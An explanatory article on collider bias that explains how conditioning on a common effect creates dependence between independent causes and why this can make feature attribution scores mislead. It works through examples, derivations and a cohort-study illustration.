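# Collider bias in feature attribution: how conditioning on a common effect makes independent features look dependent

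## Causal diagrams, conditioning and feature attribution

Collider bias is a change in the association between two variables that comes from conditioning on something they both cause. Conditioning on a variable means looking at the relation between others given its value, for instance by studying only cases that share that value. The shared effect is called a "collider" because two arrows point into it in a causal diagram. Epidemiologists have known about the problem for decades from studies of hospital patients. It also arises in machine learning, where methods that score a predictive model's inputs can give a high score to an input that is, on its own, unrelated to the quantity the model predicts.

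*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026), a review of how people reason about causes, gives the example of university admissions. Suppose academic ability and parental wealth are unrelated in the population, and a university admits students either for their ability or because their parents donate. If we learn that a student there has rich parents, we have reason to expect that student to be a little less able than others at the university, because a donation may explain the admission. Wealth doesn't affect ability in this example, and the two look related only because we are considering admitted students, whose admission depended on one or the other.

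### Independence in a table of counts

Two variables are marginally independent when, with no other variable held fixed, the value of one gives no information about the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable Z when the same is true within every group of cases that share a value of Z. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people apply to the university, of whom 200 have high ability and 300 have wealthy parents, and the university admits everyone with at least one of these advantages.

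| Group | High ability | Ordinary ability | Share with high ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants, wealthy parents | 60 | 240 | 20% |
| All applicants, other parents | 140 | 560 | 20% |
| Admitted, wealthy parents | 60 | 240 | 20% |
| Admitted, other parents | 140 | 0 | 100% |

Among all applicants, 20% have high ability whether or not their parents are wealthy, so ability and wealth are marginally independent. Among the 440 admitted students, 20% of those with wealthy parents have high ability, compared with 100% of the rest. This dependence comes entirely from selection, because the 560 applicants the university rejected all had low ability and parents who were not wealthy.

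A vertical bar means "given", so P(Y | Z) is the probability of Y given Z, and E(Y | Z) is the average of Y among cases with a given value of Z.

### Chain, fork and common effect

A causal diagram, or directed acyclic graph, has one node for each variable and an arrow for each direct causal influence. An arrow from X to Z means that changing X from outside could change Z while all other variables are held fixed. The diagram represents a set of equations, one per variable, in which each variable depends on those with arrows into it and on its own noise. The arrows may not form a loop, so to include feedback, researchers draw the same variable once for each point in time. A missing arrow is also an assumption, and often a stronger one than an arrow. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, describe such diagrams as theories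 about causal mechanisms and note that researchers with different assumptions may draw different diagrams for the same question.

A middle variable can connect two others in three ways. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) illustrates all three with periodontitis, a gum disease.

In a chain, one variable affects another through a middle variable. Higher socioeconomic position improves people's knowledge of oral hygiene, which lowers their risk of periodontitis (position → knowledge → periodontitis). If this were the only route, holding knowledge fixed would remove the association between position and periodontitis, so among people with equal knowledge, position would not help predict the disease.

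In a fork, the middle variable causes both of the others. People who own more bookshelves have less periodontitis because a higher socioeconomic position tends to bring both more books and better dental care (bookshelves ← position → periodontitis). Here too, the association disappears once the middle variable is fixed, because bookshelves don't help predict periodontitis among people of the same position.

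With a common effect, the arrows point inwards: plaque control → periodontitis ← faulty immune response. Before examining the gums, a dentist can infer nothing about a patient's immune system from how well the patient cleans their teeth. But a patient who has periodontitis despite very good plaque control very probably has a faulty immune response, because the more common cause, poor plaque control, is absent. Holding periodontitis fixed has created an association between two independent causes (the next section gives the proof).

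The rules for longer paths follow from these cases. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard version. Conditioning on the middle variable of a chain or fork blocks any path that runs through that chain or fork. A common effect blocks its path unless the analyst conditions on it or on anything it causes, directly or indirectly. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent given whatever the analyst has conditioned on. A study that recruits from a gum specialist's referral list has in effect conditioned on periodontitis, because referral is a consequence of the disease. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* counts conditioning on such a downstream variable as collider bias.

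Ambuehl and colleagues explain that chains and forks produce the same pattern of independence in data, so we cannot distinguish them by observation alone. A common effect of two unlinked causes produces a different pattern, which observation can sometimes reveal. But in general the data do not determine the whole diagram, so part of it has to come from knowledge of the subject.

Confounding, the bias that a fork produces, is easy to mix up with collider bias because conditioning can remove the first and cause the second. An analyst who ignores socioeconomic position finds a misleading link between bookshelves and gum disease, and can remove it by comparing people of equal position. Wealth and ability, however, are unrelated among all applicants, and a misleading link appears only when the analyst restricts the comparison to people who were admitted. Adjusting for every available variable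 is therefore unsafe. As Igelström and colleagues summarise, a confounder can cause bias if the analyst does not condition on it, and a collider can cause bias if the analyst does. When adjusted and unadjusted estimates disagree, choosing between them requires a view on which way the arrows run.

### The forms that conditioning takes

The simplest way to condition is to select cases, as in the lower half of the admissions table. An analyst can also keep everyone and examine admitted and rejected applicants separately, match cases so that the groups being compared have the same mix of values, or add a term to a regression. With the invented counts, regressing ability (1 for high, 0 for ordinary) on wealth across all 1,000 applicants gives a coefficient of zero. Adding admission as a second predictor changes the coefficient on wealth to −0.8, exactly the gap between 20% and 100% among the admitted,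 even though every applicant is still in the data. The Catalog of Bias entry *Collider bias* gives the example of two unrelated diseases that each put people in hospital. Studying only hospital patients distorts the relation between the diseases, and so does studying the general population while statistically controlling for hospitalisation. These methods differ in detail, since selection looks at one value of Z while a regression usually pools several, but they have the same structural problem.

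Selection often happens before any analyst sees the data. In *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins argued that various problems epidemiologists had treated separately, such as badly chosen comparison groups and patients dropping out of a study, each amount to conditioning on a common effect.

The remaining form, predicting from a known value, matters most for machine learning. A model trained to minimize squared error when predicting Y from X and Z approximates E(Y | X, Z), the average of Y among cases with those values of X and Z. Giving the model Z as an input therefore conditions on Z, even if nobody drops any cases or decides to adjust for anything.

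Setting Z differs from observing it because an intervention, written do(Z), fixes Z from outside and so cuts the arrows into it. If a court ordered the university to admit all 1,000 applicants, wealth would again give no information about ability among students.

### Features, targets and what a score may mean

In supervised machine learning, a program learns from examples to predict one variable, the target, from others, the features. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neural network that uses features such as age and existing conditions to predict whether patients in critical care will die. A feature attribution method gives each feature a score for its part in a prediction or in the model's accuracy. A global method gives age one score for the whole model, whereas a local method gives it a separate score for each patient.

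People read these scores as answers to at least two questions. One is whether an input affects the model's output, and the other is whether a feature is related to the target in the world. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) separates the two by purpose. An auditor studies the model itself, perhaps to find bugs or check it against legal norms, and may care how it behaves on combinations of inputs that never occur. A scientist uses the model to learn about the phenomenon. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) draws a similar distinction for a popular family of scores and argues that the right choice depends on the application.

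The question about the world can mean whether a feature is related to the target on its own, or whether it is related once other features are known. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, show with two small examples that neither relationship implies the other. In the first, the target is 1 when two fair coin tosses differ and 0 otherwise. Neither coin alone helps predict the target, but together they determine it. In the second, the target equals one feature exactly, and another feature is a noisy copy of the first. The copy is related to the target on its own but adds nothing once the original is known. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, also ask whether a feature has a causal effect on the target, since a feature can predict a target well without changing it. They decline to name any one sense of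 importance as the correct one.

Haufe and colleagues argue that the usual purposes of attribution, such as checking a model against expert knowledge or finding leads for research, presuppose what they call the statistical association property. Under this property, a feature may receive importance only if it is statistically associated with the target on its own. They also doubt that the question of which features a model uses is as clear as it looks. In one of their examples, one feature is the target minus an unrelated nuisance variable, and the other is the nuisance variable itself. The best linear model adds the two and recovers the target exactly. It puts full weight on the nuisance variable, but its output is statistically independent of that variable, so whether the model "uses" it depends on what the word means.

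### Two placements of the common effect

Collider bias can enter a prediction problem from different sides, depending on where the common effect sits.

In the first placement, the target Y and a feature X both cause another feature, Z. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose G follows the rule

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams (on average 60, with a standard deviation of 25), Y is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes and 0 for the others, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, so without a glucose reading the probability of diabetes is 15% whatever the patient ate. Now take a reading of 125. The rule implies a probability of about 47% if the breakfast contained 40 grams of carbohydrate, and of less than 0.2% if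 it contained 80. A good model has to take breakfast into account, although breakfast has no bearing on who has diabetes.

Breakfast is a suppressor as Haufe and colleagues define the term, a feature that is unrelated to the target on its own but improves prediction by removing noise from another feature. Older definitions differ, and some conflict. Their example is a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model can predict the disease from blood pressure more accurately when it also has the patient's age. The same structure occurs in brain research, where Weichwald and colleagues consider a stimulus and an unrelated source of brain activity that both affect a second signal. The unrelated activity helps identify which stimulus a person received, even though the stimulus had no effect on it.

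In the second placement, Z is not a feature. Two features, X and Y, both cause either the outcome under study or a case's entry into the data. When Z is the outcome, the features remain independent in a dataset that covers everyone, but selecting cases by outcome, as in a study of periodontitis patients only, can make them dependent. When Z is entry into the data, the data are already selected on Z. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, health workers were tested because of their jobs, and severely ill people were tested because they were in hospital. Among those tested, as *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* recounts, health workers were much less likely than others to have severe disease, so working in health care appeared to protect people. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, raise the same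 concern about samples of hospital patients and of volunteers. Severity is still a cause of entry if a researcher makes it the target instead of a feature, so the structure does not change.

### The standard linear example

A simplified version of the glucose problem makes exact calculation possible. Let X and Y be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

Z = X + Y + U,

where U is noise, independent of both, with mean 0 and variance s². All the variables are normal, meaning that they follow the bell curve. In the first placement Y is the target and the model predicts it from X and Z; in the second, X and Y are both features and Z is the outcome or decides which cases enter the data. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, start from a close relative, in which one feature is the target plus a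 disturbance and the other feature is the disturbance alone.

Since the three terms are independent, their variances add, and Z has variance 2 + s². Z has correlation 1/√(2 + s²) with both X and Y, which are uncorrelated with each other. The only free parameter is the noise variance s². When s² = 0, Z = 3 and X = 1 together imply Y = 2, although X alone gives no information about Y. When s² is larger, part of the remaining 2 may be noise, so X and Z determine Y less precisely.

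## Why conditioning on a common effect makes its causes dependent

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, is enough to derive the effect. Let p stand for a probability, or for a density when a variable is continuous. If X and Y are marginally independent, each pair of values (x, y) has probability p(x)p(y). Once we know that Z has the value z, the probability of the pair becomes

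p(x, y | z) = p(x) p(y) p(z | x, y) / p(z).

When X and Y are independent, Bayes' rule gives p(x, y | z) = p(x)p(y)p(z | x, y)/p(z). Dividing by p(z) only rescales the results so that they sum to one, so any dependence between X and Y given z must come from the weight p(z | x, y). X and Y stay independent given z exactly when this weight is a product of a function of x and a function of y. If the weight equals g(x)h(y), then p(x, y | z) is proportional to p(x)g(x) times p(y)h(y), so X and Y are independent given z. Conversely, if X and Y are independent given z, the weight equals p(z) times p(x | z)/p(x) times p(y | z)/p(y), which is such a product.

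When X and Y each take the values 0 and 1, the weight is a table of four numbers, where f₁₀ is the probability of z when X = 1 and Y = 0, and so on. The table splits into a factor for X times a factor for Y exactly when f₁₁f₀₀ = f₁₀f₀₁. At the invented university, either ability or wealth is enough for admission, so f₁₁, f₁₀ and f₀₁ are 1 and f₀₀ is 0. The left side is 0 and the right side is 1, so ability and wealth are dependent among the admitted.

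The condition can hold at one value of Z and fail at another. In *"Conditional Inter-Causally Independent" node distributions, a property of "noisy-or" models*, Agosta (1991, online 2013) examined a common model in which each cause that is present may independently fail to produce the effect. The effect is then absent only if every cause fails, which has a probability equal to the product of the separate failure probabilities. If a search of a house finds no paw prints, a Persian and a tabby are each less likely to live there, but whether one lives there remains independent of whether the other does. If the search does find prints, evidence for the Persian lowers the probability of the tabby.

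If Z takes two values, X and Y can be independent given each value only if one of them has no effect on Z. Independence given Z = 1 requires f₁₁f₀₀ = f₁₀f₀₁. Independence given Z = 0 requires the same equation with each f replaced by 1 − f. Expanding that equation and applying the first gives f₁₁ + f₀₀ = f₁₀ + f₀₁. Two pairs of numbers with the same sum and the same product are the same pair. So either f₁₁ = f₁₀ and f₀₀ = f₀₁, in which case Y has no effect on Z, or f₁₁ = f₀₁ and f₀₀ = f₁₀, in which case X has no effect on Z.

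### Three rules for two coins

Let X and Y be fair coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so that all four pairs are equally likely. Under the OR rule, Z is 1 if at least one coin lands heads. Under AND, Z is 1 if both do. Under XOR, Z is 1 if the coins differ.

| Rule | Value of Z | Pairs (X, Y) that remain | Correlation of X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | (1,1), (1,0), (0,1) | −1/2 |
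| OR | 0 | (0,0) | none, nothing varies |
| AND | 1 | (1,1) | none, nothing varies |
| AND | 0 | (1,0), (0,1), (0,0) | −1/2 |
| XOR | 1 | (1,0), (0,1) | −1 |
| XOR | 0 | (1,1), (0,0) | +1 |

For OR with Z = 1, each coin is heads in two of the three remaining pairs, and both are heads in one. The covariance is therefore 1/3 − (2/3)² = −1/9, each variance is 2/9, and the correlation is −1/2. The AND case with Z = 0 is the same calculation with heads and tails exchanged.

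When Z is the XOR of two coin flips X and Y, each coin completely determines the other within each group defined by Z. Yet a regression of Y on X and Z gives X a coefficient of exactly zero, because it fits one slope for both groups and the slopes of +1 and −1 cancel. The dependence appears only if the analyst adds the product XZ as a predictor; the equation Y = X + Z − 2XZ then fits every case. A zero coefficient after linear adjustment therefore doesn't prove that conditioning has left two causes independent.

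Mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another, does register this kind of dependence. For the XOR coins it rises from 0 bits to 1 bit when Z becomes known. Varley (2024), in *A Synergistic Perspective on Multivariate Computation and Causality in Complex Systems*, calculates it for two dice and their sum. The dice share no information on their own and about 1.9 bits once the sum is known, out of the 2.6 bits it takes to specify a die. The paper also gives an identity which, for marginally independent X and Y, reduces to

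I(X; Y | Z) = I(Y; Z | X) − I(Y; Z),

where I is mutual information. The dependence that conditioning creates between the causes equals the extra information Z carries about Y when X is also known. If Y is a prediction target and Z a feature, this is the amount by which knowing X makes Z a better predictor, even though X alone predicts nothing.

### The normal case

In the standard linear example, Z = X + Y + U, and p(z | x, y) is a bell curve centred on x + y with standard deviation s. As a function of x and y, it is proportional to exp(−(z − x − y)²/2s²). Expanding the square gives factors that involve only x or only y, and one that involves both, exp(−xy/s²). This last factor cannot be written as a function of x times a function of y, so X and Y are dependent at every value of z. It also gives more weight to pairs with opposite signs, which makes the dependence negative.

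The partial correlation of X and Y given Z measures its size. This is the correlation that remains after removing from both variables whatever a linear function of Z can predict, and for normal variables it equals the correlation among cases with the same Z. Pearl (2013), in *Linear Models*, gives the standard formula in terms of ordinary correlations. When X and Y are marginally independent, their own correlation drops out and the formula becomes

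r(XY | Z) = −r(XZ) r(YZ) / √((1 − r(XZ)²)(1 − r(YZ)²)).

So if Z is correlated with both causes, the result cannot be zero. In the standard example both correlations are 1/√(2 + s²). The numerator is then −1/(2 + s²), the denominator is (1 + s²)/(2 + s²), and

r(XY | Z) = −1/(1 + s²).

Given Z, the correlation between X and Y is −0.1 when the noise variance s² is 9, −0.5 when it is 1 and −0.91 when it is 0.1, and it approaches −1 as s² approaches 0. Cases with the same Z have the same sum X + Y + U. If X is one unit higher in one case than in another, Y + U must be one unit lower. On average, this decrease is divided between Y and U in proportion to their variances, 1 and s², so when s² is small, nearly all of the decrease is in Y.

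The result does not depend on the value z. Pearl remarks that this makes linear models easy to handle but limits the relationships they can represent. They cannot represent the coin example, where the correlation can vanish or change sign depending on the value of Z.

### Explaining away

Artificial intelligence researchers found the same effect when designing programs that reason from evidence to causes. *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* (Kim and Pearl, 1983) describes a Mr. Holmes whose neighbour calls to report hearing his burglar alarm. Driving home, Holmes hears a radio report of an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm, so he now thinks a burglary is less likely. Kim and Pearl wrote that the radio report "explains away" the alarm sound. Before the neighbour's call, news of an earthquake would not have changed how likely he thought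 a burglary was.

Pearl's 1988 textbook *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, quoted in *Unifying Computing and Cognition*, describes the general pattern. If either of two causes implies the effect, and the effect is present, then learning that one cause is true makes the other less credible. As an invented example, suppose that a burglary and an earthquake each occur independently with a probability of 1% on a given day, and that an alarm rings if and only if at least one of them occurs. Hearing the alarm raises the probability of a burglary from 1% to about 50%. Learning that there was an earthquake lowers it back to 1%, because the earthquake would have set off the alarm with or without a burglar. Likewise, in the admissions table, 20% of admitted students with wealthy parents have high ability, the same share as among all applicants.

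Explaining away is the most familiar form of the dependence, but some common effects produce the opposite. In *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, Henrion and Druzdzel (1990, online 2013) proved that for two-valued, marginally independent causes and an effect known to have occurred, one cause lowers the probability of the other exactly when f₁₁f₀₀ is less than f₁₀f₀₁, and raises it when f₁₁f₀₀ is greater. Their example is smoke, which is likely when flammable material and an ignition source are both present but can also have other origins. If the probability of smoke is 90% with both present and 10% otherwise, f₁₁f₀₀ is 0.09 and f₁₀f₀₁ is 0.01. If each cause is also present half the time, the probability of an ignition source given smoke is 90% with flammable material and 50% without it. Ambuehl and colleagues accordingly restrict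 explaining away to causes that can substitute for one another.

### Conditioning on a consequence of the common effect

Holmes never hears the alarm. He knows only that his neighbour called, which is a consequence of the alarm, but the earthquake report still changes how likely a burglary is. The gum specialist's referral list mentioned earlier is another example of this.

The standard linear example shows how much of the effect remains. Let W = Z + V, where V is further independent noise with variance t². Then W = X + Y + (U + V), which has the same form as Z but with noise variance s² + t². The partial correlation given W is therefore

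r(XY | W) = −1/(1 + s² + t²).

With s² = 1, the correlation is −0.5 given Z and −0.25 given a W with t² = 2. A noisier measurement weakens the dependence but never removes it. Chaudhuri and Richardson (2003, online 2012), in *Using the structure of d-connecting paths as a qualitative measure*, proved a more general result for normal variables in diagrams with only one path between any two variables. The squared partial correlation can only stay the same or shrink as the conditioning variable moves along a chain of consequences away from the common effect. They also show that this ordering can fail when there are several paths.

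For two-valued variables, an imperfect record of the common effect can weaken the dependence between the causes, but it can also create a dependence at a value where a perfect record would create none. Take the OR rule for coins and let W be a report of Z that is wrong 10% of the time. Among cases with W = 1, the correlation between the coins is −0.4, weaker than the −0.5 given Z = 1. Among cases with W = 0, it is +0.4, although given Z = 0 both coins are always tails and nothing varies. If W = 0 but the first coin landed heads, the report must be wrong, and the second coin has a 50% chance of heads. If the first coin landed tails, the report is probably right, and the chance is 10%.

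### Longer paths and d-separation

Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, turned these cases into a test, now called d-separation, that an analyst can apply to any causal diagram by tracing paths. Two variables are d-separated given a set of other variables if that set blocks every path between them under the rules given earlier.

A puzzle that Henrion and Druzdzel gave to volunteers has two common effects on one path. Harry is visiting a new acquaintance and starts to sneeze, which could mean a cold or an allergic reaction to a cat. He notices small paw prints, and then he hears a small dog bark in the next room. The path from the dog to the cold is

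dog → paw prints ← cat → allergy → sneezing ← cold.

Harry has observed both common effects, the sneezing and the prints, so the path between the dog and the cold is open. Hearing the dog therefore changes the probability that he has a cold. With the paper's numbers, that probability starts at 8%, rises to 52% when he sneezes, falls to about 27% when he sees the prints, and rises to about 45% when he hears the dog. The dog accounts for the prints, so a cat is less likely, and a cold becomes a more likely explanation for the sneezing. Most volunteers correctly judged whether the probability would rise or fall without using a formula.

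Whether a variable is a collider depends on the path. In *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by Hernán and Robins, a health-conscious personality leads people both to exercise and to have tests for precancerous lesions, while a lesion affects both the test result and the later risk of cancer. The path from exercise to cancer is

exercise ← personality → test ← lesion → cancer.

The test blocks this path, and adjusting for it would open the path, even though the test causes neither exercise nor cancer. Now suppose the test also influences how much people exercise. That adds the path exercise ← test ← lesion → cancer, where the test is the middle of a chain. Adjusting for the test blocks the new path but opens the old one, while not adjusting leaves the new path open and the old one blocked. To block both, the analyst needs to measure and adjust for another variable, such as one between the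 lesion and cancer.

### Open paths that carry no dependence

The theorem behind d-separation, as stated in *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* (2025), guarantees more when every path is blocked than when one is open. If the conditioning set blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given that set in every model that fits the diagram. If some path is open, the theorem guarantees only that at least one model with that diagram has a dependence. A model is faithful to its diagram if variables are dependent whenever a path between them is open.

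*Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) lists three ways to break faithfulness. A variable on the path may be constant, so it carries no information. One variable may be an exact copy of another, so conditioning on the copy blocks a path that the diagram shows as open. Or the effects along two paths may cancel. For example, an open window cools a room, but if a thermostat responds by turning up the heating just enough to offset this, the window and the temperature are independent despite two open paths between them.

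Collider bias can also be hidden when it cancels an existing correlation between the causes. If X and Y in the standard example instead have a correlation of 0.5 in the population, and s² = 1.5, then the variance of Z is 4.5 and its covariance with each cause is 1.5. Conditioning on Z subtracts 1.5²/4.5 = 0.5 from the covariance of X and Y, which leaves zero. An analyst who adjusted for Z would conclude that the two correlated causes were unrelated.

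The factorisation argument implies a further exception when Z records its causes separately. Suppose Z is a form with two boxes, one holding a noisy measurement of X and the other a noisy measurement of Y, with independent errors. Both causes affect the form, but whatever the boxes contain, the probability of those contents given x and y is a function of x times a function of y, so conditioning on the form creates no dependence. Dependence arises when Z combines its causes, as a sum or an admission decision does, so that we cannot tell from Z which cause was responsible.

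These exceptions are rare because an exact independence on an open path requires the model's parameters to satisfy an equation, such as f₁₁f₀₀ = f₁₀f₀₁, whose solutions form a thin surface in the space of all possible parameters. In *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, Meek (1995, online 2013) proved that, for variables with finitely many values, parameters drawn at random from any smooth distribution satisfy such an equation with probability zero. The same result was already known for linear models with normal variables. Boeken and colleagues extended the idea to models of any form, using a different notion of rarity. They showed that any unfaithful model has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it, and that a small enough change to a faithful model leaves it faithful.

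This is weak reassurance because the parameters of real systems are not drawn at random. A thermostat, for example, is designed to bring about a cancellation. Near-cancellations matter too, as Meek pointed out, because a finite dataset cannot distinguish a very weak dependence from none. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) examined how much of the parameter space lies close to a surface of exact cancellation. A large diagram can have very many of these surfaces, and the regions around them can together fill a substantial share of the space. According to *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* (2024), later work on nonlinear models confirmed the finding. This is a serious difficulty for anyone trying to learn a diagram from data. For someone who already has the diagram, an open path is a reason to expect dependence,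 but the size of the dependence has to come from a calculation or from data.

### Whether the dependence is real

Pearl reported in a 2013 paper that experienced reviewers for reputable journals had rejected papers because they did not believe that conditioning on a common effect could create bias. A milder objection is that the arithmetic is right but the dependence is unreal. Varley describes conditioning on a collider as creating "an illusion of dependency".

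The dependence is a real property of the conditioned distribution. If we know that two dice add up to seven, learning that the first shows three lets us infer that the second shows four. Pearl's 1986 paper gives a related example, in which a detector fires if any of a set of independent coins lands heads. A diagram that starts from the coins needs only an arrow from each coin to the detector, while one that starts from the detector needs a link between every pair of coins to describe the same probabilities.

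Two further inferences are mistaken. The first is that the dependence also holds in the population, as when someone concludes from the admitted students that wealthy applicants are less able than other applicants. The second is that the dependence is causal. Holmes is right to think a burglary less likely when he hears of an earthquake, but the earthquake did not prevent a burglary.

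## How strong the induced dependence is, and its sign

In the standard linear example, conditioning on Z gives its causes a correlation of −1/(1 + s²), which is always negative. When the causes and the effect are binary, there is also an exact result, but the dependence can be positive or negative.

### Two-valued causes

The odds of Y are P(Y = 1) divided by P(Y = 0), and the odds ratio between X and Y divides the odds of Y when X = 1 by the odds when X = 0. It equals 1 if the two are independent, and is below 1 for a negative association and above 1 for a positive one. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2018), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, showed that among cases with Z = z, the odds ratio between two marginally independent causes is

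f₁₁f₀₀ / (f₁₀f₀₁),

where f₁₀ is again the probability of z when X = 1 and Y = 0, and so on. Among these cases, each pair (x, y) has a share proportional to p(x)p(y) times its f. In the odds ratio, every p(x) and p(y) appears once above the line and once below, so they cancel. The odds ratio therefore doesn't depend on how common the causes are. If X and Y are already associated in the population, conditioning multiplies their existing odds ratio by the same expression.

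The dependence given Z = z is zero when the causes multiply each other's effect on the probability of z, negative when the probability with both present is lower than multiplication would give, and positive when it is higher. Suppose Z = 1 has a probability of 0.1 when neither cause is present, 0.2 when only one is, and 0.4 when both are. Each cause doubles the probability whether or not the other is present, so there is no dependence among cases with Z = 1, and the odds ratio is (0.4 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.2) = 1. For Z = 0, the corresponding probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Each cause alone multiplies the probability by 8/9, so multiplying the effects would give 0.71 with both present. The actual probability is 0.6, so the dependence is negative, with an odds ratio of (0.6 × 0.9)/(0.8 × 0.8), or about 0.84.

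The strength of the induced dependence varies greatly with how often Z occurs without either cause. Nguyen and colleagues adapt an example of a party with 100 guests, of whom 50 ate tainted food and 10 had flu, independently of each other. If each cause always produces a fever and nothing else does, 10% of the feverish guests who ate the food have flu, compared with 100% of those who did not. If 20% of the guests with neither cause also have a fever, the 100% drops to 36% and the odds ratio rises from 0 to 0.2. The dependence weakens because a fever in a guest who avoided the food may now have another origin, which makes it weaker evidence of flu.

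A regression that includes Z as a predictor pools the two groups, and its coefficient can differ from the association in either of them. Nguyen and colleagues derived the coefficient of X in a linear regression of Y on X and Z. It equals

−(average effect of X on Z) × (average effect of Y on Z) × var(Y) / (average variance of Z given X),

where each effect is a difference in the probability of Z = 1, averaged over the values of the other cause. The table applies both formulas to some invented cases and to the smoke example from the previous section, with each cause present half the time.

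| How the causes affect Z | P(Z = 1) with neither, X only, Y only, both | Odds ratio, Z = 1 | Odds ratio, Z = 0 | Coefficient of X after linear adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects multiply | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 1 | 0.84 | −0.03 |
| Effects add | 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.92 | −0.05 |
| Smoke, which needs both | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 9 | 0.11 | −0.24 |
| X raises Z, Y lowers it | 0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.09 | +0.05 |

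Nguyen and colleagues proved that if each cause raises the probability of Z = 1 whatever the value of the other, the dependence is negative in at least one of the two groups defined by Z, and the linear coefficient adjusted for Z is negative. If one cause raises the probability and the other lowers it, the same results hold with positive signs. In the smoke example, flammable material makes an ignition source much more likely among cases with smoke, yet the adjusted coefficient is −0.24 because the opposite association among cases without smoke carries more weight. An analyst who selects cases with Z = 1 and one who adjusts for Z in a regression can therefore get biases of opposite sign from the same population.

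When the effect of one cause changes direction depending on the other cause, the dependence is negative in one group and positive in the other. In the extreme case of the XOR coins, each coin's average effect on Z is zero, which is why the linear coefficient vanished.

### Interaction on the log-additive scale

The sign rule extends to causes with many values. Suppose that Z = 1 means entry into a study, and that entry follows the log-additive model

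log P(Z = 1 | X, Y) = δ₀ + δ₁X + δ₂Y + δ₃XY.

Without the last term, the effects of X and Y on the probability of entry multiply. The interaction δ₃ measures how far they depart from this pattern, and when both causes are binary, exp(δ₃) equals the odds ratio given by the formula above.

*Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* (2025) gives the resulting bias for three common regressions of Y on X among the selected cases. Selection changes the coefficient of X by δ₃ in both logistic regression, where Y is two-valued, and Poisson regression, where Y is a count. In linear regression with normal errors, the change is δ₃σ², where σ² is the residual variance of Y given X.

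In the linear case, selection multiplies the density of Y at each value of X by a factor proportional to exp(kY), where k = δ₂ + δ₃X. Multiplying a normal density with variance σ² by exp(kY) shifts its mean by kσ² and does not change its variance. Each additional unit of X therefore shifts the mean of Y by an extra δ₃σ².

Neither δ₁ nor δ₂ appears in these results, so X and Y can both strongly affect who enters a study without biasing the coefficient, as long as their effects multiply. Even when δ₃ is zero, though, if X and Y are already associated, selection that depends on Y can change their risk ratio, which compares probabilities instead of odds.

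The standard linear example almost fits this model. For a fixed z, the logarithm of the weight that conditioning puts on each pair (x, y) contains −xy/s², so δ₃ = −1/s². But it also contains −y²/2s², a squared term in Y that the result for linear regression does not allow. That term reduces the variance of Y given X from 1 to s²/(1 + s²). Multiplying this variance by −1/s² gives −1/(1 + s²), which matches the earlier calculation.

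Real selection need not follow a log-additive model, so the authors also simulated three others. Two were the logistic and probit models, and the third selected cases whose score on a hidden scale was either very low or very high. The authors combined each with the three kinds of regression, simulated 10 million cases for each setting, and varied the interaction from −0.5 to 0.5 and the share of cases selected from 10% to 90%. The bias was not proportional to the interaction in the model that generated the selection, and a little bias remained when that interaction was zero. But when the authors fitted a log-additive model to the same data, the bias closely followed the estimated δ₃, with the slopes the theory predicts, whatever share of cases had been selected. This held only for a two-valued X, because with a normally distributed X the relationship was no longer linear.

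The paper then used data from the Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children, a British study that recruited women with babies due in 1991 and 1992. It related six traits of the mothers to the sex of their child. Chance determines a child's sex at conception, so apart from the length of the pregnancy, none of the traits should be associated with sex. But by the questionnaire at age 20, only 22.0% of the sons and 35.9% of the daughters were still taking part. The table compares the logistic coefficients in the full cohort with those among the remaining participants.

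| Mother's trait | Full cohort | Participants at 20 | Change | Estimated δ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | −0.018 | 0.116 | 0.134 | 0.133 |
| Smoking before pregnancy | 0.054 | −0.149 | −0.203 | −0.238 |
| Depression | −0.051 | −0.085 | −0.034 | −0.050 |
| Length of pregnancy | −0.033 | −0.066 | −0.033 | −0.012 |
| Age at delivery | 0.008 | 0.023 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Body mass index | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

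Among the participants, better-educated mothers appeared more likely to have had sons. Maternal education raised participation proportionally more among sons than among daughters, so δ₃ was positive. At an earlier clinic visit, at about age 17, the change for education was 0.085 and the estimated δ₃ was 0.083. For all six traits and both follow-ups, the 95% confidence interval for δ₃ contained the observed change.

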